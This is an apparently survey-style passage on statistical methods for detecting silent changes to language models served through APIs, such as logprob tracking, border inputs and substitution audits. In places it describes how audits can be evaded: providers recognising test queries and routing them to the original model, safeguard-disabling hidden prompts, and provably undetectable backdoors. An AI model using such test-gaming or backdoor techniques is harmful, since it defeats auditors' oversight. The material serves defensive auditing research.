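To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models, which had between 0.5 and 8 billion weights. They trained some versions further, or fine-tuned them, on between 1 and 512 conversations, one per step. In others, they removed some of the weights or added random noise. They ran the test prompts alongside unrelated conversations so that the logprobs would fluctuate as they do on a busy server.

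They compared logprob tracking with two alternatives. One measures accuracy on 100 algebra questions from MMLU. The other, from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), compares the text of 50-token replies to 25 prompts. The table gives each method's average AUC, the chance that a changed model scores higher on the test than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

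| Method | Average AUC | Input tokens per test | Output tokens per test | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 28 | 20 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 210,000 | 9,900 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 29,000 | 20,000 | $146 |

The lead over the algebra questions is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.864 to 0.958 against 0.802 to 0.944), but the difference in cost is much clearer. The annual costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one round of prompts an hour, with each test combining replies from several hours. Collecting 20 new replies every hour would raise the annual cost of logprob tracking to about $2.80.

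Logprob tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. It was also reliable (AUC of at least 0.9) with only one weight in 1,024 missing. The algebra questions were that reliable only when about one weight in 16 was missing, and model equality testing only when half were.

The prompt was unrelated to the changes, but Chauvin and colleagues argue that it could still reveal them because fine-tuning usually affects weights throughout the model, which slightly shifts the output for almost any prompt. Longer prompts raised the AUC by only about one percentage point.

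All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. In the smallest model, one LoRA step moved the weights only 1/3,000 as far as one ordinary step. After 256 LoRA steps, the weights had moved about as far as they would in one ordinary step. The difficulty therefore seems to come mainly from how small these updates are.

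### Watching live services

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model offered by a single provider, every hour for more than four months. The monitoring periods add up to 42.8 years, so hourly tests with a 1% false-alarm rate would have raised about 3,750 false alarms. The researchers used a much stricter rule, comparing successive batches of 24 replies and reporting a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

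This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect stability because the weights are public. The rule must have missed many smaller changes. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, far more than one would expect from a single step of fine-tuning.

None of the providers confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. In one case, the names of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a new tokenizer (the software that converts between text and tokens). The 37 cases are good evidence that outputs changed without notice, but weak evidence that weights did.

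### How many answers it takes

Logprob tracking requires logprobs, which most interfaces don't return. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues therefore study how to detect changes from output tokens alone.

Suppose the weights move from θ to θ + εh. Here h is the direction of the change, a list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1, and ε is the distance. The outsider repeats one prompt and records the first token of each reply. For small changes, detectability depends on

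SNR²(h) = hᵀJᵀF⁻¹Jh

SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio. The symbols on the right mean the following:

- J is the Jacobian, a matrix of how fast each token's probability changes as each weight changes. Jh is therefore how fast the probabilities change as the weights move in direction h, which is the signal.
- F is the covariance matrix of one sampled token, which describes the noise. It equals diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the list of token probabilities and diag(p) is a matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal. The list leaves out one token, whose probability follows from the others.
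- ᵀ turns a column into a row or swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and ⁻¹ is the matrix inverse.

F is the inverse of the Fisher information about the token probabilities, not the Fisher information itself. The Fisher information about the weights is JᵀF⁻¹J.

With only two possible tokens, the matrices reduce to single numbers. If the first token has probability p and the change in weights shifts this by δ, then

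ε²·SNR² = δ² / (p(1 − p))

For a small change, this is also about twice the KL divergence between the old and new distributions, measured in nats.

We can use their theorem about the best possible test to work out how many answers an outsider needs. If the test raises false alarms 5% of the time, its chance of missing the change after n answers is approximately

P(Z ≤ 1.645 − √n · ε · SNR)

where Z is a standard bell-curve variable, which exceeds 1.645 with probability 5%. To miss only 5% of changes, the right-hand side must equal −1.645. That requires √n · ε · SNR = 3.29, and so

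n = 3.29² / (ε²·SNR²) ≈ 10.8 / (ε²·SNR²)

If ε·SNR = 0.1, an outsider needs about 1,082 answers to detect that the model has changed. With two possible tokens, this corresponds to one token's probability rising from 0.50 to 0.55. Halving the size of the change quadruples the number of answers needed.

The formula does not include the number of weights, d, so detecting a change that raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 1,082 answers whether the model has 24 weights or a trillion. By contrast, identifying a trillion 16-bit weights from one-token answers takes at least 940 billion answers.

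However, this best case assumes that the outsider knows the original probabilities exactly and knows which way they would move. An outsider who has to estimate the original probabilities from an equal number of answers needs about twice as many answers at each visit, or roughly 2,160.

### Why tied answers magnify a change

The outsider can greatly reduce these numbers by using a low temperature and a prompt for which two tokens are tied as the model's top choice. At low temperatures, even a small change in the logits can turn that even split into a clear preference. With other prompts, the model almost always returns its top token, so a small change usually leaves the answer the same.

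For two tokens, suppose the change in weights alters the gap between their logits by Δ. At temperature T,

ε²·SNR² = p(1 − p) · Δ² / T²

Lowering the temperature increases 1/T². If the tokens are tied, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4, so the change becomes easier to detect. If they are not tied, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than 1/T² grows, so the change becomes harder to detect. The table gives the approximate number of answers needed to detect a change of 0.01 in the gap, with false positive and false negative rates of 5% each.

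| Temperature | Tokens tied at first | Logits 1 apart at first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 433,000 | 550,000 |
| 0.1 | 4,330 | 24 million |
| 0.01 | 43 | About 3×10⁴⁴ |

Chauvin and colleagues prove the result for any number of tokens. As the temperature approaches zero, SNR² falls to zero if there is a single top token, but grows without limit for almost every direction of change if two or more are tied. They call prompts with tied top tokens border inputs. For the flower classifier, the equivalent is a flower near the border between two species.

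Chauvin and colleagues found many ties, although exact ties would almost never occur if logits were real numbers. They attribute the ties to rounding and to fluctuations in the served logits, which can put either of two nearly tied tokens first. The fluctuations presumably also limit sensitivity, because a much smaller change would barely affect how often each token came first.

### Finding and using border inputs

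The method finds border inputs by trial and error. It sends very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps any prompt whose answers vary. When two answers are equally likely, three attempts produce both 75% of the time. The method then collects 50 reference answers for each of five border inputs. Each later check collects only three answers per input.

A broken tie is easy to recognize because one of the two tokens disappears from the answers. Suppose an auditor collects ten answers to one border input at each of two visits and reports a change if the sets of distinct tokens differ. If the tie is intact, the chance of a false alarm is below 0.4%. If the model now always returns one token, the chance of missing the change is about 0.1%. The 20 answers from both visits hold at most 340 bits.

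With only three later answers, this rule would be unreliable, because an intact tie gives three identical answers a quarter of the time. With five border inputs, at least one intact tie would do so in 76% of checks. Chauvin and colleagues instead measure how much the token frequencies differ from the reference and average this over the five prompts. The auditor can then set the threshold according to the false-alarm rate they will accept.

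The border-input method reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered versions of nine models with up to 9 billion weights. It cost $2.20 a year, which pays for 15 queries an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. The closest other text-only method, model equality testing at temperature zero, reached 0.88 for $67, about 30 times the cost. On models changed by a single step of fine-tuning, the border-input method reached an AUC of 0.87.

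Chauvin and colleagues then looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, which covered 78 models from 34 providers. With 1,000 candidate prompts, they found at least one on 73% of the endpoints. This rose to 78% with 2,000 prompts and some extra queries to models that reason before answering. The method as it stood could not monitor the remaining endpoints. Two of these hid their reasoning, so the first token was never visible.

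In a separate trial, daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days detected eight lasting changes. In one, confirmed by its public changelog, Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. Checking one of these endpoints every hour would have cost an average of $0.52 a year.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a public service that tests endpoints every few hours and publishes a history of their changes.

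### Checking a provider against a reference

An auditor may also want to know whether a provider has ever served the model it advertises. This means comparing the provider's answers with those of a trusted copy. Gao and colleagues' test does so by counting how often two replies to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. It calculates

(average matches within the first set) + (average matches within the second set) − 2 × (average matches between the sets)

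Suppose one model answers A or B equally often and another answers A 90% of the time. Two replies match with probability 0.50 if both come from the first model, 0.82 if both come from the second, and 0.50 if one comes from each. Adding the two same-model probabilities and subtracting twice the cross-model probability gives 0.50 + 0.82 − 1.00 = 0.32, whereas identical models would give zero.

The test detected a range of alterations with a median success rate of 77.4%, using an average of ten replies per prompt. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used it to check 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta released.

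The test can miss differences between models because it compares each position separately. For example, if one model replies AA or BB with equal probability, and another replies AB or BA with equal probability, the result is zero even though the two models never give the same reply.

Later audits considered providers who substitute a cheaper model and try to hide it, often using a quantized copy, which stores the same weights in fewer bits. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers to distinguish 8-bit copies from the originals, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. Gao and colleagues' test also lost almost all its power when only 20% of the replies came from the quantized copy. Cai and colleagues found logprobs more informative, but this method requires a reference copy of the model and an interface that returns logprobs.

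*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) made better use of each reply. For each of 100 ordinary user prompts, the auditor collects one reply from the provider and 100 from a local copy of the model. The auditor then ranks the provider's reply among the local ones by how unlikely its tokens are under the local copy. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly from lowest to highest.

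Zhu and colleagues measured the detection rate at every proportion of substituted replies, from none to all, and averaged the results. The average was between 0.86 and 0.90 for hidden prompts that disabled a model's safeguards, between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit copies, and between 0.05 and 0.13 for 8-bit copies. A test that uses logprobs can therefore detect a single step of fine-tuning, while a test that uses only text can miss a much cheaper 8-bit copy.

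A provider can make the test far stronger by sharing the random seed it uses to choose tokens. The auditor can then predict almost every token, which removes most of the sampling noise. *DiFR* (2025) reports that this method detects 4-bit copies with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 output tokens.

### When a test misleads

A test can only detect changes that affect the answers it collects. A change in weights that affects only a few rare inputs, for example, may leave the probabilities for the tested prompt exactly as they were. Jh is then zero, and no number of answers will reveal the change. Single-token tests can also miss a change that makes replies shorter without affecting how they begin. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, therefore warns against treating a pass as proof that a provider is serving the right model.

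An alarm may also have a harmless cause, such as new hardware, different software or an improved system prompt. Zhu and colleagues found a provider whose replies lacked a leading space. Gao and colleagues' test flagged this provider 100% of the time, but only 21% of the time once the space was restored. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) present a test that compares answers to simple multiple-choice prompts. They report that even minor configuration changes can make an unchanged model fail the test, which they describe as testing an endpoint's behaviour rather than its weights.

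Allowing for these harmless differences can make a test much weaker. *API-TAIL* (2026) set alarm thresholds high enough to accept a range of legitimate settings, including different temperatures and system prompts. With these thresholds and 200 requests, neither Gao and colleagues' test nor the rank test detected any case where 10% of the replies came from another model.

*API-TAIL* proposes a method that first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch of replies, then counts the replies that remain very unlikely under the advertised model. Fitting the temperature removes differences that affect every reply, while replies from a substitute still stand out. In 13 of 16 settings, the method detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time, and it raised false alarms on honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release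 of the same model, it detected none of the 10% substitutions and 7% of the 25% substitutions.

All of these tests also assume that the provider treats test queries like any others. A provider who recognizes test queries could send them to the original model and send all other queries to a substitute. Repeated one-letter prompts that request a single token are easy to recognize. Zhu and colleagues used ordinary user prompts, which are harder to recognize, but they did not test their method against a provider who knew how it worked.

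Cai and colleagues suggest running models in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that can certify which software and weights it is using. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced throughput by less than 3%. The method requires the provider's cooperation, and the auditor has to trust the hardware manufacturer.

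## Why failing to recover weights is not failing to detect a change

Recovering the weights means identifying the true setting among an enormous number of possibilities, and Fano's inequality shows that this usually fails when the observations carry too few bits of information about the weights. Detecting a change only requires deciding whether the weights are the same or different. The error rate for that decision depends on how much the distribution of the auditor's observations differs between the two cases.

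### Le Cam's bound

Total variation distance (TV) measures that difference as the largest gap between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcomes in common.

Suppose a model answers a prompt with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5, and after a change it always answers A. For a single answer, the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 1, so the total variation distance is 0.5. For ten independent answers, the probability that all ten are A rises from 1/1,024 to 1, so the distance is 1,023/1,024.

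For any test whatsoever,

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV

*Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, 2023) proves this limit and shows that the best test reaches it. In the ten-answer example, the best test reports a change when all ten answers are A. It never misses the change and raises a false alarm 1 time in 1,024. If the distance is 0, the two error rates add up to at least 1, so no test does better than guessing.

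Halving the right-hand side gives a lower limit on the larger of the two error rates. *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) derives this version, known as Le Cam's two-point inequality. Neither this inequality nor the formula for the number of answers includes the number of weights.

Statisticians often use the inequality to prove that recovery is hard. If two weight settings produce nearly the same answers, nobody can tell which one is in use, so nobody can recover the weights precisely enough to separate them. But being unable to recover the weights does not imply being unable to detect a change. Someone who can recover the weights at each visit can detect any visible change by comparing the two results, but there are often much easier ways to detect it.

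### How much cheaper detection can be

A standard problem in statistics gives the clearest comparison. Suppose μ is a list of d numbers, such as the current weights minus a saved copy, which would be all zeros if nothing had changed. Each reading gives all d numbers, with independent noise of variance 1 added to each. The auditor wants either to estimate μ to within a distance ε, or only to find out whether μ is zero or at least ε away from zero.

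To make the estimate, the auditor averages n readings. The error in each of the d numbers then has variance 1/n, so the squared errors add up to about d/n. Reducing that total to ε² takes about d/ε² readings.

*Gaussian Mean Testing Made Simple* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia, 2022) gives a test that can detect a change with only about √d/ε² readings. The auditor averages n readings, averages another n separately, multiplies the matching entries of the two averages, and adds the products to get a total, Z. If μ is zero, the products are as likely to be negative as positive and mostly cancel, so Z has mean zero and standard deviation √d/n. If μ is at least ε from zero, it contributes equally to both averages, so Z has a mean of at least ε². The auditor can detect the change once √d/n is well below ε².

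Ignoring constant factors, with d = 10⁶ and ε = 0.1, estimation takes about 10⁸ readings and detection about 10⁵. To keep both of the test's error rates at 5%, Z's average must be about 3.3 times its standard deviation, which takes about 660,000 readings in total. An estimate of μ from the same readings would be off by a distance of about 1.2, or about 12 times the size of the change the test detects.

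The gap widens as d grows, and it is wider still if the auditor knows in advance which direction the change would take. The auditor can then reduce each reading to a single number, the amount of movement in that direction, and the number of readings needed to detect the change no longer depends on d. The table gives the approximate number of readings for ε = 0.1, again without constant factors.

| Numbers in the list | Estimate the change | Detect a change in an unknown direction | Detect a change in a known direction |
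|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2,400 | 490 | 100 |
| A million | 10⁸ | 10⁵ | 100 |
| A trillion | 10¹⁴ | 10⁸ | 100 |

No real telemetry reports every weight in every reading, so only the ratios between the columns are relevant to an auditor.

The advantage can also disappear if readings go missing in a way that depends on their values. *Gaussian Mean Testing under Truncation* (Canonne, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2025) shows that about √d readings are still enough if the auditor knows which values go missing. If the auditor doesn't know, and the missing share is about as large as the change, detection can take on the order of d readings, as many as estimation. If the missing share is larger than the change, no number of readings is enough, because selective losses can hide a real change or imitate one. A filter that blocks some of a language model's replies might have a similar effect.

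### Counting coincidences

Detecting a change also takes fewer samples than recovery when outputs are discrete, as tokens and labels are. Suppose a machine is supposed to issue four-digit codes at random, with all 10,000 equally likely, but it uses only 5,000 of them. An auditor collects 1,000 codes, which form 499,500 pairs. A fair machine would produce about 50 matching pairs, give or take 7, while the faulty one produces about 100, give or take 10, so the auditor can easily tell them apart. The sample contains only about 900 of the 5,000 codes in use, and seeing all 5,000 would take about 45,000 draws.

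Paninski (2008) analyses a test of this kind in *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data*. Detecting a departure of size ε from a uniform distribution over m outcomes takes about √m/ε² samples, and no test is reliable with far fewer. Estimating the whole distribution takes many more than m samples.

Canonne gives the corresponding results for any known reference distribution. Ignoring constants, for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a total variation distance of 0.1, learning the distribution takes about 13 million samples, while checking it against a known reference takes about 36,000. If the auditor has only samples from an earlier visit, the check takes about 90,000. These are worst-case figures, and a prompt with two likely answers needs far fewer samples because there is much less to check.

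### A hash detects changes but reveals almost nothing

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string that looks random. Suppose an owner publishes a 256-bit hash of a weights file, and an auditor later hashes the file again. If even one weight has changed, the two strings will almost certainly differ, because the chance of an accidental match is about 2⁻²⁵⁶, or one in 10⁷⁷. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash under the functions now in standard use.

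The auditor's telemetry could deliver a 256-bit hash in less than a second. The hash is only as large as 16 weights stored at 16 bits each, so recovering a trillion-weight model from it is almost impossible unless the auditor already has a short list of candidates. For example, someone who suspects that a service runs a particular open-weight model could confirm it by comparing the service's hash with that model's.

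A hash identifies a file but doesn't show that the file produced the answers, so a provider could hash the approved file and run another one. Comparing hashes is useful only if something links the hashed file to the computation, such as the trusted execution environments that Cai and colleagues tested. A hash also doesn't show how much has changed, since rounding one weight differently and replacing the whole model both produce an unrelated string.

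### Changes that no output can reveal

Renumbering the hidden neurons, like other symmetries, changes a file's hash but not the network's outputs, so no number of queries can detect it. Missing such a change does not harm a user.

A weight change that leaves the outputs the same may not stay harmless if the owner trains the model further. Suppose a network multiplies a positive input by a weight a, applies ReLU and multiplies the result by a weight b. Weights of 1 and 1 give the same outputs as weights of 10 and 0.1. But a small step of gradient descent changes the product ab in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. The same training example therefore moves the second network's output about 50 times as far, which can make the two networks easy to distinguish by query after one update.

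### Changes that random queries miss

Other changes are visible in principle but affect so few inputs that an auditor is unlikely to come across them. If a change affects a share q of inputs, m random queries all miss it with probability

(1 − q)ᵐ ≈ e^(−qm)

To have a 95% chance of detecting a change that affects a fraction q of inputs, the auditor needs m ≈ ln 20 / q queries, or about 3/q. If the change affects one input in a million, that is about 3 million queries. An auditor with 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of detecting it. These figures assume that every affected answer reveals the change. If only one in ten does, the auditor needs about 30 million queries.

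A service that handles a billion queries a day would give about 1,000 affected answers daily, and some users could receive far more than their share. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Vishal Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car tested on scenes that rarely include snow and then sold to someone who drives in snow on nearly every trip.

Suppose the car either always fails in snow or never does, with equal probability, and snow appears in one test scene in a million. Srivastava's bound implies that after 1,000 random scenes, any estimate of this driver's failure rate is off by at least 25 percentage points on average. The actual average error is close to 50 points, because an auditor who has seen no snow can only guess.

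Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not necessarily help. If those answers give no clue to where the affected inputs are, m queries find one with a probability of at most mq. But an auditor who suspects a problem with snow can test snowy scenes, so the figure of 3 million applies only to an auditor with no idea where to look.

### When knowing every weight is not enough

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can have a hidden property that no efficient observer can detect. For some kinds of model, this holds even if the observer has the full weights and training data. The obstacle is computing time, as in the search for a 32-bit seed, not a lack of information.

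An auditor who has both the old and new weights files can still see immediately that they differ. But even recovering all the weights does not guarantee that the auditor can work out what the difference does.

### How much drift escapes a test

If the weights are real numbers and the output probabilities vary continuously with them, a test of finite resolution will always miss some drift, because a small enough change in the weights alters the probabilities by less than the test can resolve.

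Continuity does not establish how small the change must be, though, and it could be smaller than any change a computer can store. For example, a BF16 weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012. The argument also doesn't apply to a hash, which does not vary continuously with the weights.

We can estimate the size for tests based on outputs. Let δ be the smallest KL divergence the test can resolve, measured in nats, and suppose the weights move a distance ε in direction h. The divergence is zero when ε is zero and can never be negative, so it has no slope at that point. For small changes it grows with the square of ε:

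KL ≈ ½ ε² hᵀIh

where I is the Fisher information about the weights. *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives the version for a single parameter and describes it as a classical result. Setting the divergence equal to δ and solving for ε gives the largest change that escapes:

ε ≈ √(2δ / (hᵀIh))

The squared signal-to-noise ratio, hᵀIh, determines how many answers a change detector needs. With error rates of 5% and a known direction of change, n answers are enough to detect a divergence of about 5.4/n, so detecting a divergence of 0.001 takes about 5,400 answers. If two tokens are tied, the gap between their logits can drift by about 0.09 at a temperature of 1 before that many answers reveal the change, but by only about 0.0009 at a temperature of 0.01.

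In some directions hᵀIh is zero, so the formula sets no limit on drift in those directions. Five prompts with two possible answers each give only five independent probabilities, which are sensitive to small weight changes in at most five independent directions. A model with a trillion weights has nearly a trillion other directions. A change in a random direction would almost always affect at least one of these probabilities, although the effect could be very weak. More prompts cover more directions, which may be why Chauvin and colleagues found that ten answers to each of five prompts worked better than 50 answers to one.

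### How much harm undetected drift can do

Pinsker's inequality limits the effect of an undetected change on the tested inputs:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

If the divergence is at most 0.001, the total variation distance is at most √0.0005, or about 0.022. The probability of any answer or group of answers to the tested prompt can therefore have changed by at most about 2.2 percentage points. This limit is nearly exact when two tokens each start at 50%, since a shift to 52.2% for one of them gives a divergence of about 0.001.

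A change of 2.2 points is small for a common answer but could be large for a rare one. A reply that used to appear once in a million could become 200 times as common while the divergence stayed below 0.001, and whether that matters depends on its content.

Small differences can also add up within a long reply. The divergence of a whole reply is the sum of the average divergences of its tokens, given the text before them. If each of 1,000 tokens contributed 0.001, the total would be 1, and Pinsker's inequality would allow the probability of an outcome to differ by up to 71 percentage points. A test of the first token is weak evidence about whether this has happened, because later tokens depend on text the test didn't include.

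Small changes can also accumulate over repeated updates. If each update shifts the probability of a tied answer by 2.2 points in the same direction, ten updates move it from 50% to about 72%, but an auditor who compares each version only with the previous one might miss every update. Comparing each version with the original answers largely solves this problem. The divergence grows with the square of the distance, so ten such updates raise it from 0.001 to about 0.1 and reduce the number of answers needed to detect the change from 5,400 to about 54. If the updates go in unrelated directions, the divergence grows only about tenfold, and detection takes about 540 answers.

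An auditor who keeps the original reference can bound drift fairly tightly for the tested prompts. The bound doesn't apply to other inputs, where the same change in weights could have a much larger effect.

### Whether auditors need to inspect the weights

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that rigorous audits require more than queries. Auditors cannot test every possible input, so they must guess which ones matter. They also cannot use queries to separate a model from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

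Auditors with access to the weights can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, examine the model's internal values, and train it briefly to see whether harmful abilities emerge. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. They describe an arrangement that lets auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its weights.

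*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that queries are the minimum access needed for an informative audit. It notes that they work for any type of model, carry fewer risks than deeper access, and test how the system behaves in practice. It says the need for more access depends on the context. The results of Chauvin and colleagues support the use of queries for detecting changes, since a few tokens were often enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning.

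The two sides are mostly concerned with different tasks. Casper and colleagues are looking for flaws, including ones that may have been present from the start. Comparing today's answers with last month's cannot reveal those original flaws. Their objections matter less for checking that a provider still serves the same model, particularly if a hash of the running weights is available. Well-chosen queries are also better at detecting a changed system prompt, since changing the prompt doesn't alter the weights.

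Rare failures are the strongest reason to want more than random queries, but access to the weights is not the only alternative. Srivastava calculates how many samples are enough to estimate a model's risk in real use with a probe that reads its internal state. For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 39,000 samples if the probe is perfect. However, Srivastava gives this evaluator samples of the inputs the model receives in real use, which the query-only evaluator does not have. An evaluator with those inputs could simply run the model and grade its answers, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, shows that about 740 graded answers would be enough for the same accuracy. In this comparison, having samples of real inputs helps more than having access to the model's internal state.
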